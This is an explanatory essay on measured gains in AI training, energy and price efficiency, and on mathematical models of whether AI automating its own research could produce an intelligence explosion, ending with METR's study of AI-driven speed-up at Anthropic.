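When they compared designs at several sizes, they found that the savings from a better design grew with performance. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. Their replacements, transformers, relate all the words in a passage to one another. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute used in 2023, an early transformer would need 352 times less. A better balance between model size and the quantity of training data multiplies that saving by 3.7, and all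 other improvements multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The earlier estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a total of 22,000.

Most of the measured progress therefore came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale, so the rate depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a series of modern transformers, each larger than the last but otherwise identical. Without any new invention, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over a slightly simpler transformer stays at a factor of two. Since training compute grew about 4.1-fold a year over the period, the 63% figure means that each doubling of compute widened the advantage over LSTMs by about 27%.

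The extrapolation is long, though. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial model. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ operations, while the 2023 figure is calculated for about 10²². Small errors in the slope therefore matter, and an earlier version of the paper estimated the total gain at 6,930. The finding that gains depend on scale is more reliable than any particular total.

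Better data is the other main explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design between GPT-2 and the later OLMo-2 with improvements in open training data over a similar period. They attribute most of the progress to data, although they call it naive to conclude that work on model design mattered little. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about nine billion tokens (word fragments). Newer collections draw on the whole web and use trained classifiers to choose useful pages.

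Some data improvements make training look more efficient than it was. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, called its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. But researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it doesn't show that a developer could have reached a new level of ability with so little compute.

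Figures from inside the companies could settle some of these questions. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had published the improvement in its models' pretraining perplexity over time, urged other companies to do the same, and proposed using the measure to pace AI development. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Lower perplexity can come from better software or from a larger training run, so these figures can be used to measure efficiency only if the compute used for each one is known.

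Another group of researchers measures capability per parameter, which they call density. In late 2024, they proposed a "densing law", under which the density of the best open models doubles about every three months. To calculate a model's density, they estimate how large a reference model would have to be to match its performance, then divide that size by the model's actual size. A model of four billion parameters that performs like a reference model of eight billion has a density of two. Fewer parameters make a model cheaper to run, but the densing law tracks the cost of training less closely, because developers often improve small models by training them on far more text.

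### Energy

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured the energy efficiency of models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. They gave more than 20 models about a million questions: half a million messages from real ChatGPT conversations, half a million reasoning problems, and a smaller number of exam questions. On the conversations, a model succeeded if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as a much larger model's. On the other questions, it had to give the correct answer. Software recorded power use every 50 milliseconds.

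The researchers then paired each year's best local model with a leading chip and divided the success rate by the average power. The power figures in the table follow from the other two rows.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Success rate | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
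| Success rate per watt | 0.08% | 0.18% | 0.42% |
| Average power | 293 watts | 271 watts | 171 watts |
| Gain over previous year | – | 2.27-fold | 2.32-fold |

The total gain over two years was 5.3-fold. Better models raised the success rate by a factor of 3.1, and better chips cut power by a factor of 1.7. A perfect score would be only 1.4 times the 2025 result, so any further large gain on the same questions would have to come from chips.

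Watts measure the rate of energy use, so a chip that answers twice as fast at the same power gains nothing per watt. Joules measure the energy each answer uses. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an 18-fold gain per joule over a period they give as 16 months. Chips contributed more to this gain (5.9-fold) than models did (3.1-fold).

In the main tests, chips processed one question at a time. When a data-centre chip processed 64 questions together, it produced 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule, a gain about as large as the whole measured improvement from newer models and chips. The tests also counted only the energy used by the AI chip, not by the rest of the computer or any cooling.

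### The comparison with the brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the 2025 setup used more than eight times as much power, but the chip may need that power for only a few seconds. Someone who thinks about a hard question for ten minutes uses about 12,000 joules in the brain, which the 2025 chip would use in 70 seconds. The chip would use a seventh of that energy if it answered correctly in ten seconds, and more than eight times as much if it had to work for ten minutes.

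The 20-watt figure also leaves out the rest of the body, which the brain needs to function. A resting adult body uses around 100 watts. Learning takes energy too, since twenty years of brain activity at 20 watts comes to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, not counting the energy used by parents, teachers and schools.

The machine's side of the comparison also leaves out the energy used in training. If training a model takes 20 gigawatt-hours and the model answers ten billion questions, training adds 7,200 joules to each answer, possibly more than producing the answer takes. That share shrinks as people use the model more, whereas each person has to learn separately. Brains also control movement, regulate the body and learn continuously, which a score for answering questions doesn't measure.

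*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) proposes a more general comparison, which divides a system's power by a measure of its performance across tasks, and relates this to the minimum energy physically required to erase information. The approach could in principle cover both neurons and silicon. But someone has to choose the tasks, and exam questions would favour machines while household chores would favour people.

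### Money

AI companies usually charge by the token. A falling price per token doesn't guarantee cheaper work, because newer models may use many more tokens per task, especially when they reason at length. If a user repeats a task until it succeeds, the average cost is

(price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate.

The table compares two imaginary models. The newer one charges 80% less per token but uses ten times as many tokens.

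| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens per attempt | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per success, with free checking | $0.10 | $0.125 |
| Cost per success, if checking costs $5 | $10.10 | $6.38 |

The newer model costs more per completed task when a computer can check the answers for free, but much less when a person has to check them, because it wastes less of that person's time. The price per token doesn't show either difference.

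Tracking the price of reaching a fixed test score avoids part of the problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several such estimates. According to Epoch AI's data, the price of a fixed score has fallen by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. These falls combine the effects of better software, cheaper chips, changes in profit margins, and decisions to spend more on training so that a model costs less to run. By one estimate, using ten to a hundred times more compute in training can reduce the compute needed for each answer tenfold, so lower prices for users may partly reflect higher spending on training by developers.

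*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and others that Tadepalli relies on, estimates how much of the fall in AI prices comes from better software. It uses open-weight models, which any company can run, so competition keeps their prices closer to costs. After removing hardware improvements of about 1.3-fold a year, the paper estimates that better algorithms cut the price of a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. Software and hardware together would cut the price of a given score to about a quarter each year.

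This rate is close to the 2.8-fold yearly gain in training efficiency, although the two estimates use different data and measure different quantities. Tadepalli combines them with an estimate for image recognition and with the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that does not depend on scale. The weighted result is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

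### Putting the rates together

Researchers combine these rates in a quantity called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. It is the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with older software.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. This is equivalent to a 2.83-fold yearly gain in efficiency, since a *g*-fold yearly gain gives a halving time of 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g* months. Compute per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year as chips improve, and Tadepalli cites an estimate that AI companies' spending on research compute grows 3.7-fold a year. Together, these increase physical compute by 1.3 × 3.7 = 4.8-fold a year, close to the 4.5-fold growth that Epoch AI measured for leading training runs. Multiplying by the 2.83-fold efficiency gain gives a 13.6-fold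 yearly increase in effective compute.

On a logarithmic scale, only half of that growth comes from better chips and algorithms, which raise effective compute per dollar 3.7-fold a year (1.3 × 2.83). The other half comes from larger budgets, which increase the amount of machine intelligence without making it cheaper.

The next table repeats the calculation with other efficiency estimates, keeping the same figures for chips and spending.

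| Source of the efficiency estimate | Yearly gain | Halving time | Yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 7.7 years | 5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 10-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.83-fold | 8 months | 14-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 29-fold |
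| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 48-fold |

Multiplying the factors assumes that efficiency and physical compute are independent. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the two are linked, because most of the efficiency gain appears only when training runs get larger. If physical compute stayed at its current level, annual growth would be about 9% on their figures and up to tenfold on Epoch AI's best guess. Whether machines could speed up their own improvement without more chips depends heavily on which estimate is right.

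### Are the rates themselves rising?

The estimates for training compute don't reliably show whether progress is accelerating, because they use different models, tests and statistical methods, and the later ones include more of the gains from post-training. They mostly rise by date, from 2.8-fold in 2024 to sixfold in 2025 and a best guess of tenfold since, though Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is newer than the first and lower. To test for acceleration, researchers would need to apply one method to successive periods.

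Ho, Denain and colleagues come closest to this. They found that the leading models' capability scores rose by 0.352 points a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 points a year afterwards. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, then by their equation compute accounts for about 0.25 points of each year's rise and software for the rest. The yearly efficiency gain would then have risen from about 1.8-fold to about 13-fold.

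That would be a dramatic acceleration, but the calculation probably exaggerates it. Reasoning models, which arrived later in 2024, use much more compute to answer each question, and the equation counts only training compute. Part of the apparent gain therefore comes from shifting compute from training to use. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average. A single change of slope also doesn't show that the rate is still rising.

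Capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute grew little, which Epoch AI's article describes as another sign of faster software progress. The article says a recent speed-up is possible, but that the rate before post-training became so important is uncertain. Companies publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to calculate it.

The energy data show a high rate but no acceleration. The yearly gains of 2.27-fold and 2.32-fold differ by far less than the measurement error, which is around 17% for the second figure alone. Two yearly gains are also too few to reveal anything but a very large change. The main price estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, which is too short a period to compare early and late rates.

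The record for hardware is longer and suggests that progress has slowed instead. In Kurzweil's plot, computing speed per dollar was doubling every year by 2001. *The Price of Progress* gives a 1.3-fold yearly gain, at which a doubling takes more than two and a half years. The two figures cover different kinds of machine, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but computing prices no longer support the claim that improvement keeps accelerating.

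## When would rising efficiency make growth speed up?

Rising efficiency makes growth accelerate only if it adds to research faster than further improvements become harder to find. The early accelerationist models leave out this growing difficulty, so growth in them easily reaches infinity. Later models include it, and current estimates for AI software fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration.

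### Moravec's equations

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) related the world's knowledge, *W*, to the speed of its computers, *V*. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing speed, so *V* = e^*W*. For example, if one discovery halves the computation a task needs and another doubles the number of circuits on a chip, together they make computing four times as effective.

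How computing speed then grows depends on who produces the knowledge.

- People working without machine help add knowledge at a steady rate, so d*W*/d*t* = 1 and *V* = e^*t*. This is ordinary exponential growth.
- Computers working alone add knowledge in proportion to their speed, so d*W*/d*t* = *V* and *V* = −1/*t*. Time runs from negative values up to zero, where speed becomes infinite.
- People and computers working together add knowledge at the combined rate, so d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V* and *V* = 1/(e^(−*t*) − 1). Speed again becomes infinite at time zero.

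If people and computers work together, the acceleration is barely noticeable until late. Suppose human effort alone would double computing speed every two years. Thirteen years before the point where speed would become infinite, growth would be only about 1% faster than with human effort alone. Less than three years before that point, it would still be under 60% faster.

Moravec thought *V* = e^*W* was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computation. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. But if the speed of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, and knowledge again becomes infinite in a finite time.

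In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) worked out where the boundary lies. The table shows how a quantity *x* grows from 1 under different assumptions.

| Growth equation | Solution | Value at *t* = 2 | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| d*x*/d*t* = *x* | e^*t* | 7.4 | Exponential |
| d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 + ln *x*) | exp(e^*t* − 1) | 595 | Double exponential, finite at every date |
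| d*x*/d*t* = *x*^1.1 | (10/(10 − *t*))^10 | 9.3 | Hyperbolic, infinite at *t* = 10 |
| d*x*/d*t* = *x*² | 1/(1 − *t*) | Already infinite | Hyperbolic, infinite at *t* = 1 |

Any exponent even slightly above 1 eventually produces an infinity. But a formula that reaches infinity doesn't always grow fastest beforehand. At *t* = 9, the curve with exponent 1.1 has reached ten billion, while the double exponential has reached a number with more than 3,500 digits.

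### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil set out his own version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He made computing power proportional to knowledge, *V* = *c*₁*W*, and the growth of knowledge proportional to computing power, d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*. These two equations give only exponential growth. To produce acceleration, he added the resources that society devotes to computing, *N*, and assumed that they grow exponentially too: *N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*). The growth of knowledge then becomes d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*, and the solution is

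*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄)(e^(*c*₄*t*) − 1)],

where *W*₀ is the starting amount of knowledge. This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

The acceleration in this model comes entirely from the assumption about resources. If spending on computing levelled off, knowledge would go back to growing at a constant percentage rate. Kurzweil offered a second route to a double exponential, in which knowledge gets an extra boost proportional to *W* ln *W* because each part of a network gains a little from every part added. He rejected hyperbolic growth because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

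He fitted a double exponential to twentieth-century computing data. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, his formula is

*S* = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

From this he projected that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and that of the human race around 2049. The formula requires computing per dollar to grow about 2.2-fold a year in the mid-2020s, but for AI chips it has recently grown about 1.3-fold a year.

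### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, had built a similar model two decades earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a time when machines could do the work of computer scientists. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, including machines, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *s* the yearly spending on artificial scientists. His two equations, with the letters changed slightly, are

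d*c*/d*t* = *sx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *ac*.

The first equation means that money buys artificial scientists at the going price. The second means that the price falls at a rate proportional to the number of scientists. Solomonoff set *a* at 0.173 so that the human community alone would halve the price every four years. Combining the equations gives

d*c*/d*t* = *a*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *s*.

The community's growth depends on the square of its size, so its size becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". If a year's spending could buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the whole human community (*s* = 1), the infinity point would arrive in about five years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, so a 99% cut would delay it by only about 17 years.

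Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. He said the crucial assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. He predicted only that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years.

Solomonoff and Moravec derived the shapes of their curves correctly from their equations. But the equations rest on extrapolation, mainly the assumption that a given amount of research will always cut the price of computing by the same percentage, however many discoveries people have already made.

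### Smart's compression thesis

In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart argues that the most complex systems use ever less space, time, energy and matter for each computation, a trend he calls STEM compression. His examples run from galaxies through stars and living things to brains and computers. He draws on calculations by the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson showing that, per kilogram, a brain uses tens of thousands of times more energy than the Sun releases.

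Chaisson's figures support part of this claim by showing that energy flows become denser in more complex systems. But they don't measure energy per computation, and it isn't clear what would count as a computation inside a star. The link from brains to chips is easier to test, and Smart is right that engineers have greatly reduced the space and energy each operation needs. Still, no equation connects the stages, so the thesis is an extrapolation across very different systems.

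Compression also doesn't imply acceleration, since the energy needed per computation could keep halving at fixed intervals. That energy can't keep falling forever in computers that erase information, because erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Present chips use far more than that, so they still have a lot of room to improve.

### The research-feedback model

Economists who study innovation add the difficulty that Moravec and Solomonoff left out. In their standard model, applied to AI software,

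growth rate of *A* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β).

*A* is efficiency, *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the pace. The exponent is lower if researchers often duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises.

Suppose machines do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

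The table sets β to 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

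At λ = 1.2 the formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years, but at λ = 0.8 it never does, although efficiency still rises more than a thousandfold in two decades.

Many economists would reject λ = 1.2, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. But the doubling times depend only on the difference between λ and β, so λ = 1 with β = 0.8 gives the same 0.87. Solomonoff also expected a high λ for machines, with a machine *n* times as large being much more than *n* times as productive, because human scientists share ideas slowly, through speech and writing, while the parts of a large machine could share all their information in detail.

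Two older models, Solomonoff's equation for falling prices and Moravec's for computers working alone, are special cases of this one with λ = 1 and β = 0. When β is zero, any positive λ leads to an explosion.

### Eth and Davidson's estimates

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI software could pass the threshold with no new hardware, an outcome they call a software intelligence explosion. They illustrate it with a single artificial researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same computer can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling takes only three papers and each later one takes 50% more papers than the last, each doubling takes less time, and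 the formula gives infinite efficiency after eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but growth speeds up if the number of papers needed less than doubles from one doubling to the next.

The main measure is *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time total research to date doubles. In the research-feedback model, *r* equals λ/β, so the threshold for accelerating growth is *r* = 1. Researchers can estimate *r* before machines take over the work by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort.

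Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r* from several fields, ranging from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. A rough calculation for algorithms in general gives about 4. They argued that these figures omit two things, each of which might double *r*: some techniques multiply the gains from better training, and software improvements can create new abilities as well as cut costs. Their best guess was therefore 1 to 4, which they reduced to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers always had growing amounts of hardware.

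The final range includes values above and below the threshold, and the adjustments are as large as the uncertainty they are meant to resolve. Eth and Davidson concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed fixed, but nobody could be confident either way.

They also calculated how long later doublings would take for different values of *r* if the first took a month. With *r* at 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With *r* at 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in under a year, so even a fizzle could be dramatic for a while. They assumed λ = 1 and varied β, so these times differ from those in the table, which holds β at 1.

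### Efficiency and capability

If a model uses a single measure of research effort, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can already do. These meanings are narrower than the everyday ones, so if an AI model starts writing better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts the gain as efficiency rather than capability.

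An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to rise. If only efficiency rises, the tasks that only people can do limit research output. Using Tadepalli's figure for how easily one task can substitute for another, automating half the tasks would raise output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited compute. Automating 90% would raise that limit to about 370-fold. If only capability rises, the fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of artificial researchers doesn't grow.

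The model has a threshold for each:

- efficiency returns = λη/β, which must exceed 1
- capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β), which must also exceed 1.

Here η measures how strongly better technology raises efficiency, μ measures how strongly it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ measures how easily one research task can make up for another. The lower of the two returns determines whether growth eventually accelerates.

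To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli compares the growth in efficiency, roughly 2.5-fold a year, with the growth of staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates is 1.07, barely over the threshold. To estimate the capability returns, he uses METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. In his central estimates, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute, and arrives at capability returns of 3.45.

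Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges for his inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He stresses that this percentage depends on the ranges he chose, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

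The rate of efficiency gains is very uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold gain each year, which, with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, would give efficiency returns of about 2.7. The returns fall to about 0.1 if we count only the gains that don't depend on larger training runs, using Gundlach and colleagues' measurements. These estimates are rough because most of the figures are for training AI systems, while the model is about the efficiency of running them.

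The capability estimate treats a task as automated once it is shorter than the time horizon, but a short research task can still be hard for AI if it requires judgement or has unclear goals. The model also never reaches full automation, and it can't represent machines that choose research projects better than any number of ordinary researchers could. This limitation would weaken the case for a fizzle, since many forecasts of an explosion rely on machines having such judgement.

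In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much one extra ECI point raises research productivity, instead of counting tasks. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If each point raised research productivity by about 15%, doubling efficiency would also double research productivity, which is just enough to keep growth from slowing. Their rough estimate is 9% per point, so doubling efficiency would raise research productivity by only about half. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

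### Do harder ideas stop the loop?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence for diminishing returns. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Bloom and his colleagues found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine.

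This evidence shows that β is above zero, which rules out the equations of Moravec and Solomonoff, but it doesn't show that β exceeds λ. Chip research grew 18-fold over about four decades, or about 7% a year, while chip density grew by about 35% a year. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of about seven doublings for computing hardware as a whole and five for graphics chips. If denser chips had automatically supplied the researchers to design the next ones, and factories had posed no obstacle, progress in chips would have accelerated even as ideas got harder to find.

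In the economy as a whole, research effort has grown faster than income per person, so the equivalent ratio is below 1, which is less encouraging for accelerationists. AI software appears to lie between these cases. The ratio could also fall over time, because the easiest improvements come first. Tadepalli's example is removing duplicated text from training data, which researchers can do only once.

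### Fixed compute for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of compute. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went mainly to experiments. Without chips for their experiments, a million artificial researchers might achieve little more than a thousand would.

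Whether this breaks the loop depends on the size of the experiments. Suppose progress depends on the number of experiments. If each one can test a model of fixed ability, doubling efficiency halves the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run twice as many. *R* still rises in proportion to *A*, and the threshold doesn't change. But if useful experiments need a fixed amount of compute, because an improvement that works in a small model may fail in a large one, the number of experiments stays constant, and so does *R*. With β at 1, each doubling of efficiency then takes twice as long as the last.

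Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect the more favourable case. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Artificial researchers could also find errors before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and focus on improvements that need little training. Eth and Davidson concede that past researchers may have found easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and that this would stop if hardware were fixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that most efficiency gains grow with scale, which makes this problem more serious.

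There is little direct evidence on how well research labour can replace experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of his model, so his 49% doesn't take this obstacle into account.

Training time raises a similar problem. If every new model takes months to train, the cycle can't shrink to days. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. They expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent one.

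Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part holds it back. If two steps each account for half of the computing cost, making one of them free only doubles overall efficiency. Spending can counter this slowdown, since better AI brings in revenue that companies can use to buy more chips. That loop would relax the assumption of fixed compute, but it is limited by the pace of construction and chip manufacturing, so it would probably be slower than one that needs only software.

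### Do growth curves always level off?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objects to all of these models. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that growth in nature and society follows S-curves, and that apparently exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil relied partly on Modis's list of milestones in cosmic and human history, but Modis reads the same data as an S-curve whose steepest part is already past.

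Modis is right that growth in a finite world must level off, but it can speed up first. In the standard S-curve, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *K* is the ceiling, the percentage growth rate falls from the start. In a feedback loop with a ceiling, such as d*x*/d*t* = *x*²(1 − *x*/*K*), the percentage growth rate rises until *x* reaches half of *K*. If the ceiling were 1,000 times the starting point, that rate would increase about 250-fold before falling.

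Kurzweil replies that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off. This has happened several times in computing, but his equations don't guarantee a successor. In the research-feedback model, *r* has to fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits, so the more useful question is how far away they are. Eth and Davidson see no reason why those limits should lie just above the first machines able to do all AI research, because evolution produced human intelligence without reaching the limit of what is possible. They point out that the first such machines would probably take far more computation to train than a human brain performs while growing up, which leaves room for improvement.

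### Would faster research mean greater intelligence?

Hutter raises a problem that none of these equations can settle. He describes a society of minds running inside a computer. If their hardware and simulated surroundings both become a thousand times faster, the minds notice no change, while people outside see a thousand years of events in one year. This is an explosion of speed, but none of the minds has become more intelligent.

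If the fast society makes a thousand years of discoveries in one calendar year, it could have an enormous effect on the rest of the world even if none of its members is cleverer than a good human scientist. The objection is much stronger against the claim that such minds would be incomprehensibly superior. The fast society would also have to wait for any experiment outside the computer. To its members, a chemical reaction that takes a day would seem to take almost three years.

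Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. The formal measure he helped to develop scores an agent by its average success across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. That score has a maximum, reached by an ideal agent that no real computer could run, so intelligence measured this way can approach the maximum but can't grow without limit.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning tests, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into skill at new tasks. He has since described it as a conversion ratio with an optimal value that no system can exceed. Improving it is like making a ball rounder, where each correction matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere.

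Suppose no possible learner could master a certain game in fewer than 20 rounds, and a person needs 100. Greater intelligence in Chollet's sense could then reduce the number of rounds at most fivefold. Further progress would have to come from something else, such as more experience or faster play.

That leaves machines a lot of room to improve, as Chollet acknowledges. A machine that needs 20 rounds could play them in a second, remember them perfectly and pass the skill on to a million copies. The research-feedback model assumes only that research output rises with efficiency, so faster machines and more copies could drive the feedback even if learning ability had stopped improving. Chollet's limit would slow the loop most where experience is scarce, for example in research that depends on slow physical experiments. Current language models seem to be far from the limit, since they learn from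 far more words than any child hears.

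## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Since October 2025, Anthropic has probably improved its models about twice as fast as before, and its own use of AI is probably the main reason. METR reached both conclusions in November 2026, after studying the company's internal data for 11 weeks. The study is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research. It doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating if Anthropic stopped adding chips and staff, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

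### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, they saw data including test scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

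METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the ECI, which the company calculates from internal as well as public tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani say this means Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before it.

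After weighing this result against the other evidence it had seen, METR judged that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic's published estimates were a little lower. Mowshowitz reports that the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 1.7 as the figure in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express lists three that finished training between July and October, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the report.

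### Where the trend breaks

The estimated speed-up depends on which date separates "before" from "after". Anthropic's estimates from spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was new, differ widely between two possible dates. The table shows them in points per year on Anthropic's index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from the newsletter forecastingaifutures, discusses these estimates.

| Break in the trend | Growth before | Growth after | Ratio |
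|---|---|---|---|
| At Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| At a later model | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

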